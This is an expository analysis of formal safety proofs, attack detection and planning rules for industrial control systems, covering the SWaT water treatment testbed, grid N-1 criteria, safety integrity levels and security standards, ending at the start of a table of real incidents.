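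An automatic response can also give an attacker a new way to do harm. A false high reading could trigger emergency draining and empty the tank, so Paul and colleagues work out how long draining can safely continue.

They tested one attack, which held a pump and a valve open, on a small water treatment testbed. The water level stayed below the limit when the response was fast but rose above it when the response was slow. These two runs confirm that delay matters, but not how accurate the calculated horizon is or how the system would perform against an attacker who adapts to the monitor.

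In *Applications of Model Checking in the Context of Cyber Security*, Fraser (2025) tested detection on a much larger set of cases, using a digital twin of a model hydroelectric dam. A model checker flagged any observed behaviour that the PLC programs could not produce. It caught 99.05% of anomalies, and 99.99% of its alarms were correct. But in one test set only 102 of the 561,752 changes of state were normal, so flagging every change would have made about the same share of alarms correct. An adaptive attacker would look for the roughly 1% of anomalies that the detector missed. Fraser notes that connecting a twin to a plant creates new routes for intruders, and used another model checker to find and reduce them.

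### Proofs against a named class of attacks

*A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lanotte, Merro and colleagues, 2019) defines each class of attacks by which devices an attacker can read or alter, and when. A plant tolerates an attack if the attack causes no new observable behaviour, such as an alarm, a breach of the safety limits or a shutdown.

Instead of checking every attack in a class, one can check a single "top attacker" that can do anything the class allows at any permitted time. If the plant tolerates this attacker, it tolerates every attack in the class and in any weaker class. If it does not tolerate the top attacker, it may still tolerate a particular weaker attack.

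The main example is an engine with a cooling system. The controller sends the command to start cooling only once, so an attacker who can block commands for a single moment can make the engine overheat. Simulations of the top attacker showed that an attacker could also cool the engine too far, a danger that the blocking attack did not reveal. The detector did not check for low temperatures. The simulations estimated probabilities with 99% confidence, so they are weaker evidence than the theorem about the top attacker.

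Similar methods can offer different guarantees. *A process calculus approach to correctness enforcement of PLCs* (2020) adds a monitor that corrects a PLC's behaviour even when malware forges or blocks commands and messages between controllers. Its guarantee does not cover malware that changes sensor signals inside the PLC. Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, include false sensor readings and test their method on a water treatment case study with several kinds of malware. An operator relying on the 2020 guarantee would need another defence against false readings.

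### Failures outside the proof

Every proof about a real system depends on a trusted computing base. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) defines this as everything the system relies on that the proof does not cover. For a PLC, this base usually includes the compiler, the processor and the firmware, and attackers have replaced firmware in real incidents. The base also includes the theorem's wording. *SoK* (2026), a survey of tools for verifying cryptographic proof systems, notes that a proof checker will accept a correct proof of a misstated theorem. This is true whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

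In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for failures of this kind in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. The developers of all three had published machine-checked proofs of correctness. By reviewing and testing the code, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. According to *Verifying Strong Eventual Consistency in Distributed Systems* (2017), a common cause was that the network, software libraries or operating system did not behave as the proofs assumed. MIT's lecture notes on the study, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, add that a specification can be too weak, for example by leaving open whether a system may carry out the same request twice.

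The Wi-Fi protocol WPA2 failed at a step that its security proof left out, when a device installs the encryption key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues proved that WPA2's handshake keeps the shared key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make many devices install the same key twice. This reset a counter whose values must never repeat under the same key, and the attacker could then decrypt some traffic without learning the key. Manufacturers could fix the flaw with software updates that prevent a device from reinstalling a key.

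The proof about the pump has a similar limit. It shows what the program writes to its outputs, but the safety of the pipe depends on what the pump and valve do next.

Defenders of formal verification can reply that the verified parts held up well. In a mailing-list post, Faria (2017) quotes the *Empirical Study*'s finding that all the bugs were in the specifications, the supporting tools or the code connecting the verified parts to the rest of the system. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none, although they found known protocol bugs in unverified systems. Verified compilers have a similar record. A University of Washington research proposal reports that tests found thousands of bugs in ordinary compilers but no case in which CompCert, a verified C compiler, produced wrong code.

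Machine checking probably explains part of this success. *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (2021) describes EPaxos, a protocol whose designers published a formal specification and a handwritten safety proof. Several years later, other researchers found a safety bug in the protocol itself.

Jones (2017), replying to Faria's post, objects that a fair comparison would be between verified systems and systems checked by other methods with the same resources. This is a good objection to claims that proof is the best use of a safety budget. But the absence of protocol bugs after such a long search is still strong evidence that the proofs removed most or all of the errors they covered.

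The remaining weak points matter more than their number suggests when a plant is under attack, because an intruder can look for a way around the verified program. Engineers can test these points directly. For the pump, they could confirm that the PLC is running the verified program, command the valve to shut while the pump is on, and check whether the pump stops before the pressure becomes dangerous.

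## Experiments on a water treatment testbed

Researchers rarely get access to working plants, so they mostly test security proposals in simulations or on toy systems. Castellanos and colleagues tested theirs on the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small but complete plant in Singapore. They found that an attacker who controls a single pump or valve can push the plant's water levels out of their safe range. They then changed the control programs and reported a proof that the plant stays safe if an attacker controls any one of five actuators. No program can protect the plant if the attacker controls a sixth, the valve that fills the first tank. The proof also does not cover attacks on two actuators at once.

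### Three tanks and their controllers

SWaT belongs to iTrust, a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. According to iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, the plant opened in March 2015 and purifies about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages, including chemical treatment, fine filtering and reverse osmosis.

The proofs concern the water levels in three tanks. Each tank has a motor valve at its inlet, a pump at its outlet and a PLC that commands both.

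| Tank | Normal level | Inlet valve | Time the valve takes to open or close | Outlet pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, raw water | 500 to 800 mm | MV1 | 9 s | P1 |
| 2, chemically treated water | 800 to 1,000 mm | MV2 | 7 s | P2 |
| 3, filtered water | 800 to 1,000 mm | MV3 | 7 s | P3 |

The PLC opens a tank's valve when the level falls to the lower mark and closes it when the level reaches the upper mark. P1 runs when tank 2 needs water, and P2 runs when tank 3 does. In the original rules, neither pump stops when the tank it draws from runs low. P3 runs unless an operator switches it off.

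Castellanos and colleagues modelled the plant as a hybrid system. They estimated the flow rates from recorded data. With P3 running, for example, tank 3 rises by 0.16 mm a second when MV3 is open and falls by 0.15 mm a second when it is shut. They took the switching rules from the PLC programs and wrote a tool that automates part of this work by tracing the paths through a program that lead to a given command, such as opening MV2, and listing the conditions for each path.

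### One barrier function for every attack signal

The earlier thermostat proof holds only while the thermostat controls the heater. For uniform safety, the proof must hold for every signal an attacker could send. Let u be the attacker's input and U the set of values it can take. Between switches the state follows x′ = F(x, u), and a switch moves it from x to G(x, u). The plant is uniformly safe if there is a smooth function B that is positive at every unsafe state, is zero or negative at every starting state, and satisfies

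∇B(x) · F(x, u) ≤ 0 for every u in U and every x just outside the set where B ≤ 0

B(G(x, u)) ≤ 0 for every u in U and every x where B(x) ≤ 0 and a switch can occur

The left side of the first condition is the rate at which B changes. To drift out of the safe set, the state would have to cross a thin layer where B is just above zero, and the condition prevents B from rising there. The second condition prevents a sudden switch from taking the state out of the safe set. A further condition requires every switch to lead to a state that the model covers.

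The same barrier function B has to work for every input u, so the attacker gains nothing by changing tactics. The guarantee has no time limit, unlike those from most reachable-set calculations, but someone has to find B. The thermostat's barrier function doesn't work for every input, because B rises if an attacker keeps the heater on above 22 °C.

The paper's robotic vehicle passes. Its position is (x, y), its heading is θ and its speed is v, and the attacker controls the rate of turning, u:

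x′ = v cos θ, y′ = v sin θ, θ′ = u

The operator is at the origin, and the radio reaches a distance of 1. Let p = x cos θ + y sin θ, which is positive when the vehicle faces away from the operator and negative when it faces towards the operator. The redesigned controller sets the speed to v = −p. With B = x² + y² − 1,

dB/dt = 2x·x′ + 2y·y′ = 2vp = −2p² ≤ 0

The attacker's input u does not appear in the result, because turning on the spot does not change the vehicle's distance from the operator. If the attacker points the vehicle outwards, the controller reverses it, and if the vehicle faces sideways, it stops.

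The proof still relies on the speed control and the position readings. The speed rule is also very restrictive, because the vehicle can never move farther from the operator, even when it is not under attack. A useful vehicle would need a rule that intervenes only near the edge of the range.

### Results for each actuator

Without an attack, the original plant is safe. A tank can overshoot its marks slightly because its valve takes several seconds to move, so the proof includes an allowance for this, and about 30 mm is enough for all three tanks at the measured flow rates. In normal operation, each tank's behaviour depends only on its own equipment and on the next tank. Castellanos and colleagues could therefore prove each tank safe separately, treating the next tank as a disturbance, and then combine the results.

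The original design fails under attack. If P1 stays off, P2 keeps emptying tank 2 although nothing refills it. If P2 stays off, P3 likewise keeps emptying tank 3, where the water level falls 0.15 mm a second. At that rate, the level would drop from the tank's lower mark to 750 mm, the limit used in the physical tests, in about five and a half minutes. The original program would not stop P3, though an operator who noticed in time could.

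The main change to the programs is simple. P2 and P3 each stop when their own tank reaches its lower mark, and a similar rule for P1 protects tank 1 if its inlet valve stays shut. The proof for an attack on P1 shows why this works. When tank 2 is down to 800 mm, P2 is off and no water leaves, so the level cannot fall whatever P1 does. At 1,000 mm the inlet valve starts to close, and the level can rise by at most 0.29 mm a second while it does so. For levels near or above the upper mark, the barrier function is

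B = (L − 800)(L − 1000 − h)

where L is the level in millimetres and h is an allowance that grows with the valve's timer, slightly faster than the water can rise. It never needs to exceed about 4 × 7 × 0.29 ≈ 8 mm. Tank 2 therefore stays between 800 and about 1,008 mm for every possible sequence of commands to P1. The real overshoot in the model is closer to 2 mm, so the bound is cautious. As printed, the timer in the equations keeps counting after the valve has finished moving and soon leaves its permitted range. It should stop at 7 seconds, and the argument works with that correction.

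| Compromised actuator | Original programs | Changed programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Safe | Safe |
| P1 or P2 | Unsafe | Safe, with a barrier function that covers every signal |
| P3 | Not among the unsafe cases | Reported safe, without a separate proof |
| MV2 or MV3 | Unsafe | Safe if the attacker holds the valve open or shut |
| MV1 | Unsafe | Tank 1 can still overflow |
| Two or more | Unsafe | No guarantee |

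Castellanos and colleagues describe all five actuators in the second, third and fourth rows as proved safe, but the evidence is weaker for MV2 and MV3. For these two valves, the appendix contains only short arguments about a valve held in one position. The arguments probably extend to a valve that keeps moving, because the pump before the tank stops at the upper mark and the pump after it stops at the lower mark, whatever the valve's position. The paper does not include that proof.

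MV1 is an exception because the plant cannot stop tank 1 from filling while this valve is open. The water level rises by 0.41 mm a second even when P1 is running, so an attacker who holds MV1 open will eventually make the tank overflow. In the abstract, Castellanos and colleagues describe the modified system as "secure against arbitrary, single-actuator attacks", which is broader than what they proved, although the paper's conclusion states the exception.

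They suggest rebuilding the plant so that water enters tank 1 no faster than P1 can remove it. The principle is the same as for the smaller valve in *DARIA*, but this may not be enough, because the current program stops P1 whenever tank 2 is full. An overflow pipe or an independent shut-off valve might be simpler. For a defender with a limited budget, the result also shows that MV1 is the actuator that most needs protection.

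The changed programs let one device compensate for another. If P1 fails to fill tank 2, P2 stops emptying it. This does not help if the attacker controls both devices. The paper reports that the water levels stay safe if an attacker merely keeps P1 and P2 running, so not every attack on two actuators is dangerous. But the proof does not guarantee safety against attacks on two actuators in general.

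The guarantee holds only if the attacker controls no more than one actuator. Castellanos and colleagues point out that an attacker can compromise actuators individually, but each PLC commands both a valve and a pump, so an intruder who takes over a whole PLC controls at least two actuators and the guarantee no longer applies. The proof also assumes that the level readings are true, because P2 cannot stop in time if its PLC receives a false level for tank 2. Finally, iTrust notes that the SCADA system can override the PLC programs, so the guarantee assumes that an intruder does not use it to bypass the new rules.

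### What counts as safe

The unsafe set is defined only by water levels. Castellanos and colleagues mention that a pump running against a shut valve can damage the valve through pressure, and the PLCs normally coordinate the two to prevent this. An attack on one PLC can disrupt this coordination while all three water levels stay normal. Paul and colleagues address this danger separately, in a case study where a second PLC reopens the valve whenever the pump is running.

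A safe plant may still stop supplying water. If an attacker keeps P1 off, the changed programs eventually stop P2 and then P3, so the tanks keep their water but customers receive none. For a waterworks, a long interruption may be as serious as a damaged pump. SWaT's PLCs can shut the plant down when the readings indicate danger, so *Toward 'verifying' a Water Treatment System* (2017) examines how often such shutdowns occur instead of whether a safety violation is possible, though a defender would want to know both.

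The new rules could also cause some wear. They allow P2 to run when tank 2 is at 800 mm or above, and require it to stop at 800 mm or below. With no gap between the two thresholds, the pump could switch on and off repeatedly around that level. A gap like the one in the thermostat's rule would prevent this.

### Tests on the real plant

Castellanos and colleagues report physical tests of attacks on P1 and P2. With the original programs, both attacks brought a tank below 750 mm, 50 mm under its normal minimum. With the changed programs, the controllers reacted to the low level and kept it from falling to 750 mm. The SCADA system also raised an alarm when a pump's state did not match its command, but the safety result does not depend on anyone noticing the alarm.

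The tests confirm that the predicted failure can happen and that the new rules work on real PLCs and pumps, with delays that the equations leave out. The 50 mm margin helps with these delays, because the model assumes that a pump stops as soon as its PLC signals it to.

The team also compared the model with 50 minutes of data from the plant. The model followed all three levels closely, while an earlier simulator drifted well away from them. The model also matched several shorter recordings under different operating conditions. The comparison is visual, with no error figures, and is better evidence about normal operation than about behaviour during an attack. Still, even a mathematically correct theorem about the earlier simulator would have been much less informative about the real plant.

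The tests cover very few of the possible attacks. If a tester sets one pump to on or off every ten seconds for ten minutes, there are 2⁶⁰ possible sequences, about a billion billion. The larger dataset that iTrust provides for research on SWaT contains only 41 attacks over four days. No test programme could cover a meaningful share of the possibilities, so confidence that P1 is harmless in the untested cases has to come from the theorem. The physical tests mainly support the theorem's assumptions. They provide no such support for P3, MV2 or MV3, which the reported tests did not attack.

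### Cost and scale

The work took Castellanos and colleagues several months. They had to model the plant, model it again under attack, and then prove each claim or find a counterexample. The models and proofs fill an appendix of about 20 pages. In the attack model, they could no longer treat the tanks as a simple chain, because the flow between two tanks depends on the actual states of both the pump and the valve between them.

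Finding a valid barrier function is a large part of the difficulty. An engineer may find one by understanding the physics or by splitting the plant into parts, as the team did here. For more complicated plants, programs can search for one numerically or learn one from data. Someone still has to check that any candidate meets the conditions everywhere.

The team estimates that the approach suits plants with 20 to 50 sensors and actuators, a range that excludes power grids but still goes beyond what they demonstrated. They place SWaT in this range, and according to *SRLR* (2025), a paper on detecting attacks on PLCs, the plant's dataset records 51 sensors and actuators. But the proofs include only three level sensors, three valves and three pumps, and the model omits chemical dosing, filter pressure and reverse osmosis. The study does not establish that a plant with 50 devices can be proved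 safe, though this may be feasible if most of the devices interact as little as SWaT's tanks do.

### Detecting a compromised controller

The SWaT guarantee does not cover an attacker who takes over a whole PLC. Adepu, Brasser and colleagues (2018), in *Control Behavior Integrity for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested Scadman, a system meant to detect such an attacker. Scadman runs on a separate computer and compares what all the PLCs report with what their programs and the physics of the plant would allow.

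A paint factory example illustrates the idea. One PLC opens the valves that pour colours into a can, and another weighs the can and moves it along when it is full. If an intruder in the first PLC opens a valve but reports it shut, the second PLC still measures the extra weight, because the false report does not change the can's weight.

Scadman merges the programs of all the PLCs into one. In each cycle, it starts from the last accepted state and uses a physical model to predict a range for every sensor reading. It then runs the merged program over the whole range and records every command that a correct PLC could give. If the second PLC is programmed to move the can at 100 units of weight and the predicted weight is between 99 and 101, Scadman accepts the decision whether or not the PLC moves the can. It raises an alarm if a reported reading or command falls outside the permitted values.

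Scadman detected all the attacks in tests on a water treatment testbed, with no false alarms at its normal thresholds. Adepu and colleagues argue that a simulation would have been a poor test, because it would only have compared their model of the plant with someone else's. Scadman leaves the PLC programs unchanged, so any safety certification they have remains valid. The changes Castellanos and colleagues made could require recertification in a plant that must be certified.

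However, Scadman does not prove that the plant stays safe. An alarm helps only if someone can respond before the levels become dangerous. The tests again cover a limited set of attacks. Because Scadman uses the reported state as its starting point after each cycle, small errors could build up. Adepu and colleagues say that Scadman could check several cycles together to catch slow changes, but its predictions would then be less precise.

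It also needs some of the PLCs to be honest. They consider this realistic because PLCs may come from different manufacturers, sit on separate parts of the network or have a physical switch that blocks remote changes. The first reason does not apply to SWaT. According to iTrust, all its PLCs come from one manufacturer, so a flaw in one could be present in the others.

The two defences could work together. The changed programs protect the levels even if no one detects the attack, as long as the attacker controls only one of the covered actuators. Scadman could warn of a larger intrusion that those programs cannot withstand.

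### Later work

Castellanos and colleagues released their model as open-source software, but no other team seems to have published a replication of their SWaT tests. The two physical runs by Paul and colleagues, described earlier, used a smaller testbed called miniSWaT.

Researchers have extended the theory. *Control Barrier Function-Based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* uses a barrier condition as a detector and switches to a recovery controller when needed. It proves that the detector misses no attacks of the kind the paper considers. *Secondary Safety Control for Systems with Sector Bounded Nonlinearities* (2025) adds a second controller that makes the plant less vulnerable without having to detect attacks. It assumes that some sensors and actuators are well protected. The SWaT proof needs a similar assumption, because P2 can make up for an attack on P1 only if P2 is secure.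 *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) addresses the harder problem of multiple attacks.

Rajabinezhad and Zuo (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Attack-Resilient CLF-CBF Quadratic Programs*, replace the usual limit on the size of false commands with the assumption that the attack grows no faster than exponentially, and adjust the controller to compensate. Their guarantee is weaker than uniform safety, because the state may leave the safe set as long as it returns within a finite time. That may be acceptable for a room that briefly gets too warm, but not for a tank that overflows. Cancelling an attack of unlimited size would also require an actuator of unlimited strength, and real pumps are limited. The evidence so far is theoretical and numerical, so it is not yet clear how well the method would work on a plant like SWaT.

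## Grid planning rules and safety ratings that assume independent failures

Grid operators and plant designers rely mainly on rules about equipment failure. A grid must survive the loss of any single major component, and a safety device must work when needed with at least a stated probability. Operators and designers rarely have proofs like the one for the water treatment testbed. No grid operator appears to have published a certificate against an adaptive adversary, and the main European and North American rules do not require one. The security rules in those regions require firms to assess risks, install protective measures and prepare for incidents. European operators must also keep a confidential security plan, so some may do more than is publicly known.

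### The N-1 criterion

Suppose three identical lines connect two regions. Each can carry 500 MW and is carrying 300 MW, for a total of 900 MW. If one line fails, the other two carry 450 MW each, which is within their limits, so the connection meets the N-1 criterion. If a second line fails before anyone reacts, the last one has to carry all 900 MW. Its protection relay disconnects it to prevent damage, and the regions lose their connection.

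Meeting the criterion reduces usable capacity. The three lines could carry 1,500 MW if none ever failed. The operator must limit the flow to 1,000 MW to survive the loss of any one line, and to 500 MW to survive the loss of any two. Guarding against the second loss reduces usable capacity by as much as guarding against the first, although two lines rarely fail together by accident.

After the first failure, the operator has to cut the flow from 900 MW to 500 MW to meet the criterion again with two lines. Until then, the connection cannot withstand another loss. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), which contains the EU's operating rules for transmission grids, does not require operators to meet the criterion while they prepare and carry out such corrections, or during switching. It also exempts cases where the consequences would stay local, unless a member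 state decides otherwise. A second random failure is unlikely to happen before the flow has been cut, but an attacker who causes the first outage can time the second to happen then.

### How a contingency study works

A contingency is the loss of one or more components, and a contingency study simulates every contingency on a list. NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* describes how planners do this in North America, where NERC writes the reliability standards. Planners build a computer model of the future grid, including forecast demand and generation. For each contingency, they remove everything that relays and automatic controls would disconnect and simulate what follows, such as generators shutting down because the voltage is too low, or further lines opening because they are overloaded. The grid must remain stable, stay within equipment and voltage limits, and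 avoid cascading failures. Planners repeat the study for peak and off-peak demand and vary assumptions such as the demand forecast.

European operators also run contingency studies during live operation, at least once every 15 minutes. These studies start from real-time measurements, so false data can make their results wrong.

The list of contingencies plays the same role as the input set W in a certificate. Because the list is finite, planners can simulate every entry instead of computing a reachable set. However, each simulation covers only one starting state and assumes that relays and controls work as designed, which may not be true if an intruder has changed their settings.

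The study also does not cover contingencies outside its list. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single losses but 499,500 possible pairs. Computers could probably simulate all the pairs for many grids. The larger obstacle is the cost of running the grid so that it would survive the loss of any pair, as the three lines show.

### Which multiple outages the rules cover

The European regulation sorts contingencies into three classes. An ordinary contingency is the loss of a single line, generator or similar component. An exceptional contingency is the loss of several components through a common cause. An out-of-range contingency is the simultaneous loss of several components without a common cause, or a loss of generation larger than the grid's reserves are designed for. Operators must list ordinary contingencies and some exceptional ones, but not out-of-range ones.

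ACER, the EU agency for cooperation between energy regulators, explains in its *Methodology for coordinating operational security analysis* (2019) which exceptional contingencies belong on the list. For example, two lines on the same tower belong there if their location, the weather or the age of the equipment makes a joint failure more likely, or if losing both would have unacceptable consequences. In the second case, operators may consider whether the cost of preventing those consequences is proportionate.

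| Outage | European operating rules | North American planning rules |
|---|---|---|
| One component | The grid must stay within its limits, apart from the exemptions above | The grid must stay within its limits, normally without cutting off other customers |
| Two lines on the same tower | On the list if likely enough or serious enough | The grid must stay within its limits, but operators may cut off some customers |
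| Two unrelated lines, with time to adjust in between | The N-1 criterion applies again after the adjustment | The grid must stay within its limits, but operators may cut off some customers |
| Two unrelated lines, with no time to adjust | Out of range | An extreme event |
| A successful cyberattack | Covered by the confidential security plan | An extreme event |

In North America, planners who find that the grid would fail one of the first three tests must draw up a plan to fix the problem. For extreme events, they study the cases they expect to be most severe. If a case leads to cascading failures, they must evaluate ways to make it less likely or less harmful, but the standard does not require them to carry any out.

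The third and fourth rows can involve the same two lines. They differ in whether operators have time to adjust the grid between the failures, and an attacker can decide that. NERC's standard lists a successful cyberattack, alongside wildfires and hurricanes, as one possible cause of losing two generating stations, but it does not specify how many stations or substations an attacker might reach.

The European rules could arguably treat an attack as a common cause, since one intruder may open several breakers. But ACER does not list attacks among the factors that make a joint failure more likely, and the methodology classes the loss of two independent lines as out of range. An operator could still add such a case because of its consequences. ACER has since revised the methodology, and its summary of the latest changes mainly concerns which parts of neighbouring grids an operator must monitor.

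Regulators have extended the rules when they recognised other shared causes of failure. The current North American standard, which Texas RE (2024) says took effect in July 2023, covers faults that occur when a protection system has no backup for a failed part. *NERC Reliability Standard TPL-008-1* (Kang, 2025) describes a separate new standard for extreme heat and cold, which can disable many generators at once. US regulators ordered this standard to fill a gap in the existing rules. They could do something similar for coordinated attacks, although a worst credible attack is harder to define than a worst credible cold spell.

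### Reserves for a reference loss

When a power station fails, demand exceeds supply and the grid's frequency falls. Reserves must replace the missing power within seconds. A European Commission regulation requires the fastest reserve to cover sudden imbalances up to a set size, called the reference incident. For continental Europe this is 3,000 MW in either direction, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. Smaller European grids generally use the largest imbalance that a single failure could cause.

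In continental Europe, the fast reserve responds in proportion to the change in frequency and reaches its full output at a deviation of 0.2 Hz:

reserve in use = 3,000 MW × (frequency deviation / 0.2 Hz), up to 3,000 MW

At that deviation or more, half of the reserve must be active within 15 seconds and all of it within 30. If the grid loses 1,500 MW, this reserve alone would hold the frequency drop at 0.1 Hz once it has had time to respond. If the grid loses 4,000 MW, the reserve has too little control authority, like the controller facing two attackers. It reaches its limit at 3,000 MW and leaves a gap of 1,000 MW. Motors that use less power as they slow down may cover part of the gap, and automatic load shedding may have to cover the rest.

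If the reserves work, they can cover any loss within the limit, whether accidental or deliberate. The regulation lets no single unit provide more than 5% (150 MW) of the fast reserve in continental Europe, so an intruder who disables one unit removes little of it. An intruder who exploits software shared by many units could remove much more.

Slower reserves, which restore the frequency to normal, must cover the largest single loss in their area. Together with replacement reserves, they must also be large enough to have covered past imbalances at least 99% of the time. Operators may also size the fast reserve so that it falls short no more than once in 20 years. These targets are sensible for forecasting errors and breakdowns. But, as with the tank's two inlets, operators can infer little from past data about how large an attack could be.

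### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies it to chemical plants and other process industries. Both rate each protective function, such as shutting a valve when the pressure gets too high, by its safety integrity level (SIL).

| Level | How often the function may fail when needed | Faults it must usually tolerate |
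|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Less than once in 10 demands, down to once in 100 | 0 |
| SIL 2 | Less than once in 100 demands, down to once in 1,000 | 0 |
| SIL 3 | Less than once in 1,000 demands, down to once in 10,000 | 1 |
| SIL 4 | Less than once in 10,000 demands, down to once in 100,000 | 2 |

These figures apply to functions that the plant needs no more than once a year. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the standards limit the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The last column gives the redundancy that IEC 61511 generally requires. A SIL 3 function, for example, must still work after one device fails.

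A safety device may sit idle for months, so it can fail without anyone noticing until the next test. Suppose such a failure happens about once in 50 years and engineers test the device annually. The chance that it has failed is close to zero just after a test and about 2% just before the next, so it averages about 1%. Testing twice a year would halve that average.

### Two devices that fail together

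Suppose a plant has two such devices, and either can shut it down. Each fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or once in 10,000 demands. In practice, both may fail for the same reason, such as a manufacturing defect, a flood or a mistake by the technician who services them. Engineers allow for this with a common-cause factor β, the share of each device's failures that also affect the other. If p is the chance that one device fails, the chance that both fail is approximately

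βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β = 5%, this is

0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0005 + 0.00009 = 0.00059

or about once in 1,700 demands. This is about six times as often as for independent devices, and shared causes account for about 85% of the joint failures. Both results still fall within the SIL 3 band.

A third copy of the device would help much less than independence would suggest. If all three failed independently, they would fail together once in a million demands. In the simplest common-cause model, where a shared cause disables all three, they fail together about once in 2,000. Engineers can improve safety more by reducing β, for instance by using devices from different makers, wiring them separately and having different people maintain them. IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating β from such measures, with typical values between 0.5% and 10%.

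Neither figure applies when one attacker controls both devices, because they then fail whenever the attacker wants them to. Raising β does not solve this, because p counts only ordinary breakdowns, and even β = 100% gives one failure in 100 demands. If the attacker controls just one device, the other still protects the plant, but the chance of failure rises from one in 1,700 demands to one in 100.

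The rating also assumes that dangerous conditions arise independently of device failures. If the plant needs its safety function once every ten years, the two devices with a 5% common-cause factor would allow an accident about once in 17,000 years. An attacker who disables both devices and then raises the pressure makes the failures and the dangerous condition coincide. Attackers have already gained access to a safety controller, at a Saudi plant in 2017.

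IEC 61511 has required a security risk assessment of the safety system since its 2016 edition, and IEC 61508 calls for a threat analysis where malicious action is reasonably foreseeable. These assessments can lead to better protection, but the SIL still does not measure the probability of surviving an attack. Ordinary failure rates are a better guide to how a device will perform during a remote attack if it has no software or network connection, such as a spring-loaded relief valve.

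### What the security standards require

Security standards deal with attackers directly, but they mainly require firms to follow a process. Under IEC 62443, an international series for industrial control systems, owners divide a plant into zones, control the connections between them and choose a target security level for each zone. Level 1 is meant to protect against accidental or casual misuse, and level 4 against skilled, well-funded and highly motivated attackers. The levels resemble SILs but do not express a probability. A zone meets its level by having the required protections, such as login controls. The standard does not require proof that the physical process would stay safe if an attacker got past them.

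NERC's critical infrastructure protection rules are mandatory for the North American transmission grid and large generators. Firms must classify their control systems by how much harm their misuse could cause, then restrict access, manage software updates, train staff and prepare for incidents. One of the rules, CIP-014, is closer to a contingency study because it requires owners to identify substations whose loss could cause instability or cascading failures. Owners must also plan how to protect those substations from physical attack, but the rule does not require the grid to survive if that protection fails.

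In the EU, the NIS2 directive requires firms in important sectors to take security measures proportionate to their risks and to give early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. The European Commission has added a network code on cybersecurity for cross-border electricity flows. According to a presentation by ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European transmission operators, the code's main duties for firms are to install minimum or advanced protections, run a security management system, take part in exercises and demonstrate compliance. These duties are still taking effect. ACER's updated guidance on performance data provides for a first phase before regulators formally designate the firms whose failure would matter most.

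The code's risk assessments do consider coordinated attacks. ENTSO-E and EU DSO Entity's *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment Methodologies* (2025), a proposal by the associations of transmission and distribution operators, covers only malicious incidents. It requires assessors to consider attacks on several firms and any cascading effects. The associations' accompanying *Supporting document for the methodologies for cybersecurity risk assessments* (2025) points out that an attacker may deliberately target several firms that each seem too small to matter. The thresholds for individual firms may therefore need to be lower.

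The number of firms an attacker could hit at once is left to a later assessment. Any guarantee would depend heavily on this number, just as a guarantee about false sensor readings depends on how many sensors may be false. Geography may be a poor guide to it. ENTSO-E's *Explanatory Note for Methodology to Identify Regional Electricity Crisis Scenarios* (2020) gives the example of an attack that exploits one flaw in software used by operators in several countries, which need not share a border.

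### How useful the rules are against attackers

There is a strong case for these rules. They take little work to apply compared with proving a whole grid safe, and engineers can use them on networks far too large for current proof tools. They also improve with experience. For example, ACER based its recent changes on recommendations from an expert panel that investigated the separation of the continental European grid on 8 January 2021.

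The rules also limit the harm from many attacks, because a spare line or a reserve generator helps regardless of what caused the outage. In the simulated Texas grid described earlier, the same kind of margin kept false data from overloading lines during normal operation. With this margin, an attacker has to disable more equipment or find a weaker point to do the same damage, and security controls make both harder.

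Critics can reply that attackers choose combinations of failures that are very unlikely to happen by chance. Suppose each of a grid's 1,000 components fails about once in 11 years, and that 100 of the 499,500 possible pairs would cause a blackout if both components failed within the same hour. If failures are independent, some pair fails within the same hour about once every two years, but a dangerous pair does so only about once in 11,000 years. Planners have good reason to spend their money elsewhere if accidents are the only concern, but an attacker who has studied the grid can pick one of the 100 dangerous pairs and disable both components.

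This criticism seems right, but it does not mean that grids should be able to survive every pair of failures. In the three-line example, this requirement would halve the usable capacity, and an attacker might still disable all three lines. The defender-attacker-defender models described earlier offer a more selective approach.

Planners could also change what they count as a single failure. If one password or software flaw gives access to ten substations, they could list the loss of all ten as one contingency, much as they already do with two lines on the same tower. Where the grid could not survive that event, separating the substations' control systems may cost less than building new lines. According to MLex's *Strengthen EU electricity grid security rules, operators’ association says* (2026), ENTSO-E, the operators' association, has asked for common EU standards to protect grids against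 physical, cyber and hybrid threats. European bodies are also discussing a revision of the 2017 operating rules, according to ENTSO-E's April minutes (2026), and they could use it to add attacks of this kind.

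## What incident reports show: Ukraine, Triton, Poland and the United Kingdom

Since 2015, attackers have cut off electricity in Ukraine, tampered with the safety system of a Saudi plant, stopped a turbine in Poland and reportedly shut down a small power plant in the United Kingdom. None of the controllers involved is known to have had a certificate, so these incidents are not evidence of how well a certificate survives an attack, but they do show which assumptions attackers have already broken. In most of them, the physical process behaved as engineers would expect, but intruders could send commands or disable equipment that a proof would normally treat as under the defender's control.

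| Incident | Physical effect | Recovery | Assumption in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 23 December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power | One to six hours, by manual operation | Only operators send commands |
| Ukraine, 17 December 2016 | Kyiv lost about a fifth of its supply | Just over an hour, by manual operation | Protection relays work when power returns |
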